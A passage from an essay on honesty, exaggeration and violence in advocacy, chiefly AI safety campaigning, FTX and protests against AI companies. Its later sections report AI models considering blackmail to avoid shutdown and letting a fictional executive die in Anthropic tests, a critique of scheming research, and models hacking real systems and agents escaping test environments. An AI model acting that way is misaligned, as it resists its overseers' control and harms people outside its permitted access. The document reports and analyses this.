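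One experiment about one American controversy is limited evidence for this conclusion. The researchers could assign who was told that the monologue was false but not who held a moral conviction, and people with strong convictions may also know more about an issue or distrust fact-checkers more. The monologue also came from a political speaker, whom listeners may expect to stretch the truth more than a scientist would.

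The experiment also tested onlookers rather than liars. Elizabeth Mullen and Janice Nadler came closer to testing liars in 2008. They had people read about a court decision that offended their moral convictions, and found them more likely than others to keep a borrowed pen. That suggests that moral outrage can loosen people's own standards, but keeping a pen is much less serious than forging a study. *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction*, a 2025 review, argues more generally that moral commitments strengthen people's tendency to favour evidence for their own side.

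Later experiments suggest that predictions are particularly easy to excuse. In 2022, Beth Anne Helgason and Daniel Effron reported six studies with about 3,600 people, in which participants judged a falsehood less harshly after imagining how it might come true. Listeners can easily imagine this for nearly every claim about a coming catastrophe. Sympathetic listeners could tell themselves, for example, that Hallam's prediction of six billion deaths might still prove right.

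### What happens to trust after an exaggeration comes out

In the break-even calculation, c is the harm done by exposure, which depends on how much less people believe the next warning. Much of the experimental work on exposed falsehoods concerns politicians. In 2020 Briony Swire-Thompson and colleagues showed Americans true and false statements by Donald Trump or Bernie Sanders, then told them which were false. People mostly accepted the corrections. Their feelings about the politician hardly changed when true and false statements were equal in number, and became only slightly less favorable when the false ones outnumbered the true.

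The 2026 study *Tolerance for democratic norm violations increases when sincerity replaces accuracy* found that people tolerated more rule-breaking from a politician whom the researchers had described as truthful. It suggests that honesty counts for more when something draws attention to it. If so, a movement that makes "tell the truth" its first demand, as Extinction Rebellion did, should lose more than most when caught exaggerating.

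Public reactions to politicians are a poor guide to reactions to scientists and campaigners, because voters often have other reasons to stay loyal, while an expert who issues warnings has little to offer except being right. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn tested such warnings in 2015, in a game where players decided each night whether to pay to salt roads against ice. Players trusted the advice less, and made worse decisions, when it had often warned of ice that never came. A slightly lower rate of false alarms made no significant difference, but giving players the probability of ice helped. An occasional overstatement may therefore do a forecaster little harm, but habitual overstatement does real damage.

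There is also evidence that admitting uncertainty can increase trust. In 2019 Lauren Howe and colleagues showed a national sample of Americans a prediction of sea-level rise. Some people saw only the central estimate, some also saw the worst case, and some saw the central estimate with both the best and worst cases. The full range increased trust in the scientists, but adding only the worst case did not. The benefit disappeared when the message also said that storm surges made the full effects impossible to predict. Stephen Schneider feared that audiences would not listen to caveats. This experiment suggests that he was too pessimistic about caveats that give a plain range, though he may have been right about those that leave the uncertainty open-ended.

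Admitting mistakes also seems to help. In experiments published in 2021, Marlene Altenmüller and colleagues found that people had more trust in researchers who criticised their own earlier work. Carl Sagan's admission about the Kuwait oil fires may have damaged trust in him less than the error did, although the researchers in these experiments had made ordinary scientific mistakes, not ones that frightened the public.

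This evidence is more limited than the evidence on violence, which includes studies of hundreds of historical campaigns and several elections, and a combined analysis of many experiments. A good test of deceptive campaigning would show people that an advocate had exaggerated, then measure some months later whether the same people believed the advocate's next warning. None of the experiments above did all of that, so any estimate of c is still largely a guess.

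### What surveys and experiments leave out

Most of these studies measure what people think shortly after reading about a protest, and the M25 surveys covered little more than two weeks. Governments often act years later, for reasons that have little to do with average opinion. Coercive campaigns often bypass the public altogether. Huntingdon's bank and insurers, for example, cared about their staff's safety rather than small shifts in public opinion.

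Participants in these experiments judge invented groups, which have no history, allies or enemies, from two neutral paragraphs. By contrast, most people in Britain had heard of Just Stop Oil, usually through hostile newspaper coverage. Climate Matters' *Study of the month* summarises research by Hendrik Meyer and colleagues, which found that the German press covered Last Generation mainly as a story about extremism and crime. Readers who learn about a radical group from such coverage may be more likely to blame the whole movement. If so, experiments with neutral descriptions overstate how useful radical flanks are.

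Published results may also be unrepresentative, because a surprising effect is easier to publish than no effect. Climate Matters also describes a 2025 review of radical flank research by Chamberlain and Madsen, which found that radicals usually either helped or harmed the moderates, more often harming them when violence was involved. If the typical effect is as small as 0.14 standard deviations, the shortage of studies finding no change is suspicious, because most small studies should fail to detect an effect of that size. For violence, the bias could instead keep favorable results from being published, since few researchers would want to report that riots work.

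Some researchers now register their plans before collecting data, which makes it harder to hide a disappointing result. The second experiment by Simpson and colleagues and the French experiment were both registered this way, but their results still differ. The positive result appeared in a journal in 2022. The French result circulated as a preprint, and Kane posted his replication on a website for statistical reports, so anyone who read only journals could have missed the two clearest failures to find a radical flank effect.

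## Honesty norms and their breaches among people worried about AI, 2008 to 2026

Many of the first people to worry about advanced AI learned of the danger from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who founded LessWrong in 2009. He wrote about errors in human reasoning as much as about AI, so his readers were debating when to lie years before they campaigned publicly. They were strictest about false statements, but most of their later quarrels have been about true statements that leave something out.

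### Yudkowsky's case for distrusting yourself

In his October 2008 essay *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Yudkowsky argued that people have inherited "corrupted hardware", brains that make self-serving acts feel altruistic. In his account, some of our ancestors seized power in the sincere belief that it would help the tribe, then used it to benefit themselves and left more descendants. He concluded that people who know this should not put much trust in their feeling that a good cause requires them to cheat.

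A campaigner's feeling that a lie would help her cause may be weak evidence that it would. In an invented example, only 10 of every 1,000 tempting lies would help. The campaigner correctly approves 9 of those 10, but her bias also leads her to approve 198 of the other 990. Only 9 of the 207 lies she approves, about 4%, would help. She would do better to follow a flat rule against lying, even though it forbids the 9 useful ones.

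Yudkowsky still thought consequences were what ultimately mattered. He would not have imposed the same rule on an AI that estimated consequences accurately, and he wrote that creatures who overestimated the harm of selfish acts would need the opposite rule. His argument therefore depends on people being biased in their own favour, which he inferred from evolution and history rather than measurements.

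Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a more detailed rule in *Meta-Honesty* (2018). He had long tried never to say anything literally false, but he would lie to Nazis about Jews in the attic, so that rule was incomplete. Refusing to answer is not a general solution either. A man who will not say where he was last night reveals that he has something to hide, unless he also refuses to answer when he has nothing to hide.

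The new rule is that a person should be at least as honest as an unusually honest person, and should be completely honest with anyone who asks in what kinds of situation she would lie. Yudkowsky tested the rule by asking himself whether he would hide a bank robbery he had committed during a mental breakdown. He thought he might, to protect his work, but he would tell people whose dealings with him depended on his reliability. He warned that being willing to admit to a lie in theory does not make it permissible. People should make only those exceptions they would defend in public, a standard close to Sissela Bok's publicity test.

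A rule against lying still leaves many ways to mislead. *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful*, a reply to Yudkowsky, objects that ordinary language is ambiguous, so "literally false" is a less definite standard than it appears. Yudkowsky had cited seven experiments, with 3,883 participants, on lies meant to help the listener. Speakers often thought it more ethical to leave something out than to tell such a lie, while listeners often thought the reverse. He acknowledged that his own preference for silence over falsehood might do more for his conscience than for anyone else.

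### What effective altruists concluded from FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried became the best-known test of these ideas. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, had introduced him to the movement. Bankman-Fried built the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, said he would give away about 99% of his fortune, and set up a foundation that funded AI safety research, among other causes. FTX collapsed in November 2022 because it had let his trading firm, Alameda Research, use customers' deposits. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. An appeals court upheld the conviction and sentence in June 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Appeals court upholds fraud conviction of Sam Bankman-Fried* (2026).

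Effective altruists condemned the fraud within days. The Centre for Effective Altruism said in its *Statement on recent events* (2022) that any executives who had lied to customers had not followed the movement's principles. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who described himself as about as committed a utilitarian as anyone could be, went further in *We must be very clear* (2022). He used Yudkowsky's idea of "corrupted hardware" to argue that even a utilitarian should refuse to commit fraud for charity, and added that people who firmly commit to honesty are easier to cooperate with.

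A commenter objected that these benefits were surely not infinite, and that "a few billion is quite a lot." Another replied that this is what people tell themselves before their fraud is exposed and costs far more billions than it raised. Others pointed out that condemning FTX took little sacrifice now that it could no longer fund anyone. The Alignment Research Center promised to return the $1.25 million it had received from FTX's foundation, and did so in November 2023.

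One long-standing member disliked the condemnations because some of the people who now rejected all fraud "unequivocally" had often talked with him about when it was right to lie to officials. By the standard of *Meta-Honesty*, they should have told the public about those exceptions too.

In *Personal reflections on FTX*, MacAskill (2024) blamed misplaced trust and poor governance. He had assumed that people devoted to helping others would also be honest, but now thought that effective altruists were probably no less likely than similar people to commit crimes. FTX had no functioning board, risk department or chief financial officer. Several colleagues had left Alameda in 2018 after a dispute with Bankman-Fried, and some had accused him of dishonesty. When FTX then grew enormously, many people took this as proof that the critics had been wrong.

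Ryan Carey, replying to another commenter on MacAskill's post, put more of the blame on the movement and its ideas. He said that Bankman-Fried had argued online a decade earlier that stealing was not wrong in principle, and that a group made up mostly of effective altruists had committed the fraud. He also claimed that effective altruists were responsible for more than 10% of the largest financial frauds in history, but a percentage based on so few cases is weak evidence. His first point is stronger, because Bankman-Fried's philosophy gave him an unusually good excuse for the fraud, whether or not it caused it.

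The movement was slower to explain its own part. On the advice of lawyers and investigators, MacAskill did not speak publicly about FTX in any detail for almost a year and a half. A law firm investigated for Effective Ventures, the charity on whose board he sat, but *To what extent and how did EA indirectly contribute to...*, an essay on the movement's forum, reports that nobody had reviewed the movement's indirect role in the fraud more widely. One of MacAskill's readers advised effective altruists to present themselves only as victims, because admitting mistakes would hurt their reputation. Another replied that outsiders would not believe that claim without evidence.

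### Is it dishonest to ask for less than you want?

FTX deceived its customers about money. The main dispute over honesty with the public about AI began in 2023, when Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture published *Lying is Cowardice, Not Strategy*. They had met many people who privately thought the world should stop trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as humans. In public, these people supported weaker measures because they expected politicians to dismiss anyone who asked for a halt.

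Leahy and Alfour called this lying because they thought that anyone who hides their beliefs in a way that predictably misleads others is a liar, whatever their intentions. They said the lying was for personal gain, because people who seem moderate gain influence and keep their friends at AI companies. Yudkowsky had warned about this self-serving bias.

Leahy and Alfour's main example was the "responsible scaling policy", in which a company promises to pause if its models become dangerous before it has adequate safeguards. Some safety advocates had promoted these policies as a pragmatic middle way between a moratorium and doing nothing. As a result, Leahy and Alfour wrote, people kept telling them that most of the AI safety community opposed a halt, and every advocate who kept quiet had made it harder for the others to speak.

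The most popular reply objected to the word "lying". It argued that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 if she thinks only $15 can pass, and that she becomes dishonest only if she misrepresents her preference elsewhere. Similarly, an advocate might believe that a sane world would stop, but that scaling policies are the best measure available in this one.

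That seems right about the policy, but it does not excuse everyone Leahy and Alfour had in mind. Everybody knows that campaigners for a $15 minimum wage might like more, but a minister who hears an AI expert recommend company safety policies may reasonably infer that the expert thinks they are enough. If the expert knows this and wants the minister to believe it, her selective omission is deceptive, even if it is not a lie. She can avoid this with one sentence saying that she would prefer a halt but thinks the proposal would help.

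Some of the people they suspected were also hiding nothing. They criticised the safety researcher Paul Christiano for his "silence", but he wrote that same month that a lasting global pause would significantly reduce the risk if the world united behind it. Others in the community did not think development should stop.

*Deep honesty*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also gives a practical argument for saying more. Perceptive listeners who notice a sales pitch tend to lose interest without saying so, and the speaker seldom learns whom she has put off. The essay accepts partial answers when the listener wants no more, as when a border guard asks a visitor the purpose of her trip. A lawmaker deciding how to regulate a technology probably wants a fuller answer.

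### What ControlAI's signatures prove

Alfour later designed a campaign to test his view. ControlAI, a British group, briefs lawmakers directly about the risk that superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, could cause human extinction, and then asks for their public support. In *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* (February 2026), Alfour reported that ControlAI had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year and that 112 supported its campaign, although policy experts had warned him that politicians would not be receptive to this message. The House of Lords had also held two debates that January, one on extinction risk and one on a possible moratorium.

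A critic counted only 35 members of the House of Commons among the 112 politicians, about 5% of the 650 MPs. The rest sat in the House of Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. He searched for what five of the MPs had said about AI and found one speech about superintelligence. He also found that 33 MPs had signed another AI motion that month, which suggested to him that such support is easy to get. Alfour replied that he had meant to show that the experts were wrong about what politicians would listen to, not to measure his group's whole effect.

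He did show that. But he also accused other organisations of favouring clever projects over honest ones, and described his own approach as the one that works. Supporting that last claim requires a comparison with the moderate approach, which he did not provide.

By 5 May 2026, ControlAI had 125 supporters and had won over about 48.5% of the previously uncommitted politicians it met, according to lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. The post concludes that the campaign is among the fastest in recent British politics. Its two authors belong to a volunteer community that some ControlAI staff helped to found, and they disclosed the conflict of interest. Their figures look less impressive with only MPs counted:

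| Campaign | What lawmakers did | Total | Period | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Signed its statement | 125, about 46 of them MPs | 16 months | About 35 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature) | Backed a bill | 246, including 192 MPs | 5.5 years | About 35 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | Signed up to the campaign | 87 MPs | 12 months | 87 |
| The Big Ask (climate law) | Signed a parliamentary motion | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | About 118 |

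On that measure ControlAI was no faster than Zero Hour and slower than the other two. Its achievement is still notable, because only about three of its staff worked on the British parliament and most lawmakers had never heard of the subject. But the campaigns chosen for comparison were well known and fairly successful, and none was an AI campaign with a softer message.

Lawmakers who back the statement agree that prominent people have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, that superintelligence would endanger national and global security, and that Britain should deliver the binding regulation its government had promised. They do not have to say that extinction is likely or that all AGI development should stop, as Leahy and Alfour had wanted advocates to say in 2023. So even the most direct campaign has asked for something a moderate politician can accept, though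 its staff are open about why they want it.

Defenders of softer messages can point to polls cited in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, in which 89% of British people want an independent AI regulator with real powers and 80% of Americans want safety rules even if AI develops more slowly. Most people apparently do not need to hear about extinction to want regulation. But governments had done little with that support, so a softer message may not be enough to produce laws. A fair test would give some lawmakers the full argument and others only the acceptable part, then compare what they did a year later.

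The same discussion covered a campaign that ControlAI had run before its superintelligence campaign, against deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, videos or recordings of real people. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said the deepfake campaign had used cherry-picked statistics to make the problem look much bigger than it was. He guessed that ControlAI had acted in bad faith and mainly wanted to slow AI down. Alfour denied that the campaign was misleading. He said the web page was for ordinary readers and a longer report contained the arguments. He asked Habryka to say which passages overstated the danger.

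Habryka did not prove bad faith. People do use deepfakes for fraud and non-consensual sexual images, and someone can oppose that and also fear extinction. However, Alfour had written that ControlAI began with short campaigns partly to get funding started, and that these covered many subjects besides extinction. He admitted that his group had once done some of what he was now criticising in others.

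### How deceptive is the community?

In a broader argument on LessWrong in November 2025, one user guessed that people are more likely to meet someone actively trying to mislead them when dealing with the AI safety community than when dealing with political parties, universities, religions or large corporations. The user thought only AI companies and the US military called for more suspicion.

One critic argued that AI safety advocates were more capable than politicians and planned more carefully how to change people's minds, and that many also believed good results justify a great deal. The critic did not think they told more falsehoods than politicians, but thought a typical politician or priest puts much less effort into deceiving any particular person. The critic's main examples were FTX and Leverage Research, a secretive research group with ties to the same community.

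Another user had spent ten years in the community without seeing anyone make such plans, and thought those two groups were extreme cases. This user's employer explained AI risk to policymakers and put great effort into finding explanations that worked, including holding many trial sessions with volunteers. But its staff were also strict about saying only what they believed and being open about their uncertainty. The user also checked each argument against AI by asking whether the same argument would justify shutting down social media. The critic answered that most people test their explanations but neglect the honesty.

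The participants disagreed partly about who belongs to the community. The critic estimated that about half its members work for AI companies, so any judgment of the community's honesty depends heavily on whether they are included. The critic also conceded that one cannot tell from two notorious groups how common deception is. Nobody in the discussion had counted cases, and a critic who has had to deal with the worst ones will naturally remember them.

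A third participant suspected that self-deception was more common than planned deception. Once people see that a claim helps their cause, they stop questioning it and soon sincerely believe it. That fits the records of the older movements, in which exaggeration by sincere people was far more common than proven lies. Honesty norms are weak protection against self-deception because sincere people do not think they are breaking them. Other people have to check the claims, as readers did within days in the dispute over vegan health claims.

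### Paid videos and the word "murder"

Such checks work best among people who read long arguments, and campaigners have increasingly turned to people who watch online videos. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (April 2026) describes an eight-week fellowship in California for people who make such videos. Participants had to devote 60% of their output during it to AI's effects on society. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, had funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month.

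ControlAI had an obvious reason to pay for videos, which was that they drew far more views than its own. The videos on its channel together received just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration got 1.6 million and a sponsored episode of the science show *SciShow* got 1.8 million. Paying for a video is not deceptive if viewers know who paid. *SciShow*'s Hank Green told the newspaper that he leaned towards thinking it "silly" to expect AI to kill everyone, but that he wanted viewers to hear a range of opinions.

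Titles are a bigger problem. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which a chatbot considered blackmail to avoid being shut down. Few people watched it. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views.

The word had some basis, since many models in one of Anthropic's tests cancelled an emergency alert and left a fictional executive to die. But Anthropic had built an extremely contrived situation to see whether a model would ever do this, and nobody was in danger. A viewer who saw only the title would not know that. Like Carl Sagan's article in *Parade*, the title presented an extreme case without its conditions, and the audience rewarded it.

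### Weak evidence for scheming

In 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, raised a related objection to the experiments themselves. Their paper, *Lessons from a Chimp*, criticises research on whether AI systems "scheme", meaning secretly and strategically pursue goals their developers do not want.

"Lessons from a Chimp" (2025) compared research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach sign language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe reportedly signed "water" and then "bird" on seeing a swan, and some researchers took this as a new compound word. She might have been naming the water and the bird separately. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later studied recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and concluded that Nim was mostly copying his teachers.

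Summerfield and colleagues saw similar faults in work on scheming. Researchers relied too much on striking anecdotes, described models in terms of human motives, and often had no clear theory of what would count as scheming. Some experiments also lacked a proper control condition. For example, if a model behaves badly after being told to pursue a goal no matter what, researchers also need to test it without that instruction, because it may only be doing what it was told or acting out a story.

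The critics, whose job is to look for such dangers, questioned the evidence but did not claim that AI is safe. Their criticism gives no reason to think that the experimenters were dishonest, and Anthropic had said openly that its scenarios were artificial. But a cautious result can become a frightening one in stages, as a laboratory publishes it, a campaigner picks out the worst example and a video maker writes the title, even though each of them may be able to defend their own step.

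### Do the warnings serve AI companies?

Opponents also say that warnings about AI help the companies that build it. Some argue that a company advertises its product's power by calling it dangerous. Political groups funded by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Donald Trump have promoted the claim that AI safety campaigners want rules that would favour Anthropic. The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that two of the movement's biggest donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic.

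Those ties are a good reason to check what the campaigners say, but they do not explain why many campaigners want a ban on superintelligence, which would also stop Anthropic from building it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and criticised its safety practices, denied that advocates raise the alarm to help AI companies. He saw the opposite risk, that people who are "too cozy" with the companies avoid proposing anything that would really hurt them. That resembles Leahy and Alfour's complaint, and it suggests that financial ties would more often lead advocates to understate their views than to exaggerate them.

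### Forecasts that can fail

Kokotajlo now leads the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI automates AI research and quickly becomes superintelligent. Its authors regarded 2027 as a plausible or even the single most likely year for the key developments, but several expected them to take longer. Readers who saw only the title could mistake one scenario for a firm prediction.

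However, the group published its probabilities and calculations, which let others find mistakes. In June 2025 a blogger called titotal published a long criticism of the model behind the forecast, and the group acknowledged some of the errors. Later that year Kokotajlo changed his own forecast to a later date, although this made the warning less urgent.

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project reversed direction and moved its forecasts sharply earlier in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the update's forecasters now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development a great deal. Previously, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave only even odds of its arriving before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

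Forecasts like these can still be wrong or biased, and a group that becomes famous for a short timeline has some reason to keep it short. But anyone will be able to check them within about 14 months. Roger Hallam's forecast of six billion deaths "this century", by contrast, cannot be proved wrong in his lifetime. The AI forecasters have also moved their dates both earlier and later, and explained why.

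### Models that broke into real systems

The strongest recent evidence of misbehaviour by AI models came from the companies that develop them. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three.

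Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments, and Reuters reported in December that European regulators were planning formal investigations of the two companies. These disclosures weaken the idea that AI companies publicise danger only to advertise. They also answer part of the criticism that experiments are contrived, because these incidents had real victims.

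But these incidents are not evidence of scheming in Summerfield's sense. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases, and the models were doing the task they had been given, but on systems they should not have accessed. A campaigner would be exaggerating if she wrote that Claude had plotted to escape, but she could truthfully write that several companies' models had hacked strangers by accident and that the developers had failed to prevent it.

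## Protest, threats and violence over AI, 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful models for at least six months. No company stopped. Over the next three years, some people who agreed with the letter organised marches, blockades and hunger strikes. In 2026 prosecutors accused a young man who had written about human extinction of trying to kill the head of OpenAI.

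### PauseAI and Stop AI

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in the Dutch city of Utrecht in May 2023 and took its name from the open letter. According to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026), the group held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, and the Future of Life Institute is now its largest funder. PauseAI forbids violence and other illegal acts, and relies on permitted demonstrations, petitions and meetings with politicians. Holly Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology, leads a separate organisation called PauseAI US.

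Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter were both involved in PauseAI, but they wanted to break the law. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. In 2024 the two men founded Stop AI, which wants a ban on artificial general intelligence. Its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, but they say they are nonviolent and they act openly, so this is ordinary civil disobedience.

The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament split over the same question in 1960, although Bertrand Russell left that organisation by choice. Elmore says her group vets its volunteers and controls its messages tightly so that nobody associates it with extreme views. People expelled from PauseAI can still act on their own, though not in its name.

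Stop AI's members also used their court cases to attract attention. In November 2025 someone from their defence team served a subpoena on OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre. Reichstadter went to jail the next month, accused of defying a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI's premises.

### The hunger strikes of 2025

In September 2025 Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters. The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025) describes three men taking part across the two cities. The London strike took place at Google DeepMind's offices. Michaël Trazzi, one of the strikers there, wanted DeepMind's chief executive to say publicly that the company would stop releasing its most advanced models if the other leading companies did too.

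A hunger strike is an odd coercive tactic because the striker suffers almost all the harm. It puts pressure on a company only if the managers care about the striker or about bad publicity. People who shared Reichstadter's fears disagreed about whether Anthropic's managers would care. Some argued online that Anthropic was a good target because many of its employees worried about AI themselves and would discuss the strike at work. Others replied that people who risk their lives for a cause have usually overestimated how much doing so will help, and that praising them would encourage imitators.

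Reichstadter ended his strike after 30 days on vitamins and electrolytes. UnHerd (2026) reports that the strikes received a good deal of press coverage but that neither company responded. Trazzi turned to marches. In March 2026 he helped organise one past the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. According to Futurism, he called it the biggest AI safety protest in American history so far.

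### The alarm over Sam Kirchner

In November 2025 Kirchner allegedly assaulted Matthew Hall, another of Stop AI's leaders, during an argument. Stop AI said in a public statement that Hall had refused to give Kirchner access to money, and that Kirchner had renounced nonviolence in a way that made Hall fear Kirchner might buy a weapon and use it against AI company employees. The group expelled Kirchner and told the police.

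On 21 November, Stop AI members found Kirchner's home in Oakland unlocked and empty. They warned the security teams of the major American AI companies and then the public. Callers told police that he had threatened to go to OpenAI's offices and "murder people", although Stop AI said it knew of no specific threat. OpenAI told its staff to stay inside.

No attack followed, and nobody has established what Kirchner intended. He was still missing in July 2026.

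His colleagues' warning hurt them, because newspapers then connected Stop AI with a death threat. But an attack they had known about and not reported would have done far more damage, first to the victims and then to every group with a similar name. They could act quickly because Stop AI was small enough for its members to notice when one of them changed. The activists who opposed Extinction Rebellion's protest on London's trains had no similar power over the people who carried it out.

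### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Before dawn on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house in San Francisco, starting a small fire on top of a metal gate. Less than an hour later, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, allegedly hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told guards he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there. Nobody was hurt at either site, according to the Associated Press's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026).

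Prosecutors say police found a document on him that discussed "our impending extinction" and threatened Altman. He allegedly wrote that if he was going to urge others to kill, he had to "lead by example" and show that he was "fully sincere". He had also listed the names and addresses of executives and investors at other AI companies.

He had little connection to PauseAI, according to the group's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), though some commentators called him a PauseAI activist. He had joined its public server on the chat platform Discord about two years earlier and posted 34 messages, but he had no role in the group, attended no events and took part in no campaigns. None of the messages explicitly called for violence, but moderators had found one ambiguous and warned him. In December 2025 he had written, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act,"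 which could be read as a call to join a march or as a call to violence.

PauseAI also disclosed that after the attack a moderator began deleting the man's messages, as its moderators normally did when they banned someone. It said the moderator stopped when colleagues realised that investigators might need them. This admission makes the group's account more believable, because it had a reason to play down the connection. Discord and the police can also easily check the number of messages.

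He had also tried Stop AI's online forum. According to the group, he introduced himself, asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, received a firm yes and never posted again. Both groups therefore enforced their rules, but those rules could not stop someone from leaving and making plans alone.

Moreno-Gama faces eight state charges, including two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard. He pleaded not guilty on 5 May. He also faces federal charges over explosives and an unregistered firearm. A judge refused bail, citing what he called lengthy planning, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*. A prosecutor said Moreno-Gama had spent weeks arranging a car, a gun, ammunition and kerosene.

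His lawyers say he was psychotic. He had worked in a pizzeria and attended community college, and he had no criminal record. He began seeing a psychiatrist in February. One of his lawyers called the case "a property crime at best" (Bloomberg Government, *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*, 2026). She also said he had publicly supported peaceful ways of dealing with AI, according to Newsday (2026). In June police were looking for a young woman they thought might have helped him. She had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout two days before the attack (Maxwell, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026).

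On 8 July, the court heard that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, meaning treatment instead of prosecution, but his lawyers were not asking for it at that stage. The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). He had not yet been tried, so the prosecution's account of his motives was still an allegation.

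### Arrests and another hunger strike at Anthropic

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time on 19 November 2026, in the largest stock market launch on record. More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters. They included Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from the company in September and accused AI leaders of "gambling with our lives", according to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026).

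Many protesters wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. Anthropic says on its website that this is not inevitable but could "come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". Police arrested four people, including Reichstadter, for blocking Anthropic's front doors. An officer said each would get a ticket and a court date and then go free (Pho 2026, *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*). Stop AI's members have so far been punished lightly for their blockades compared with the British activists who went to prison for years for blocking the M25 motorway.

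Police also arrested at least four people at Nasdaq's building in New York that day, but those protesters had different complaints. They thought the share sale would expose workers' pensions to an AI bubble, and they objected to the American military's use of Claude (Wilkins, 2026, *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic's IPO*). KQED's summary nevertheless described the protests in both cities as about AI risk.

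Elliot Callender, aged 22, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters on 23 November. He wanted the company to stop work on recursive self-improvement, stop developing AI altogether, and spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty (Davis (2026), in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*). He was open about the pressure he hoped to create, saying that it would be "bad press for Anthropic" if he had to go without food for more than 40 days, and that OpenAI might be next (quoted by Ferreira (2026), in *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*).

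Callender listed eight conditions and promised to end the hunger strike if Anthropic met any one of them. One was to spend 80% of its revenue on lobbying, which no company would agree to. A much more reasonable one was to warn that "AI might kill everyone" (TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026)). Anthropic had already told investors, in the paperwork for its share sale, that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", so Callender was in effect asking it to tell everyone else the same thing in plainer words.

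Henry Spira had also offered companies an affordable way to end his campaigns, but his advertisements could hurt Revlon's sales, while Anthropic could expect few customers to leave because of one man outside. Anthropic could also fear that giving in would attract more hunger strikers. Callender reached his tenth day on 2 December, according to *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026), which contrasts AI safety advocates' urgent warnings with their reluctance to take drastic measures.

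### Does expecting extinction justify violence?

Some critics think this reluctance is illogical. They argue that people may use force to defend themselves and others, so anyone who really believes AI companies are about to kill everyone should be willing to attack those companies. On this view, peaceful advocates either do not believe what they say or have not yet acted on it.

The self-defence argument is incomplete, because most accounts permit force only when it is necessary and has a reasonable chance of averting the harm. Killing an executive does not meet that test, because the company would appoint another and its competitors would carry on. If the leading company were six months ahead of its nearest rival, even destroying it would delay the most advanced AI by at most about six months, unless the shock also changed what governments did.

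Violence would probably push governments away from what the attackers want. Advocates expect it to bring repression and to make officials less willing to listen to anyone who warns about AI. The British government responded to years of harassment of Huntingdon Life Sciences by giving the company a bank account and insurance. The local US attorney promised to treat the attack on Altman's home as domestic terrorism.

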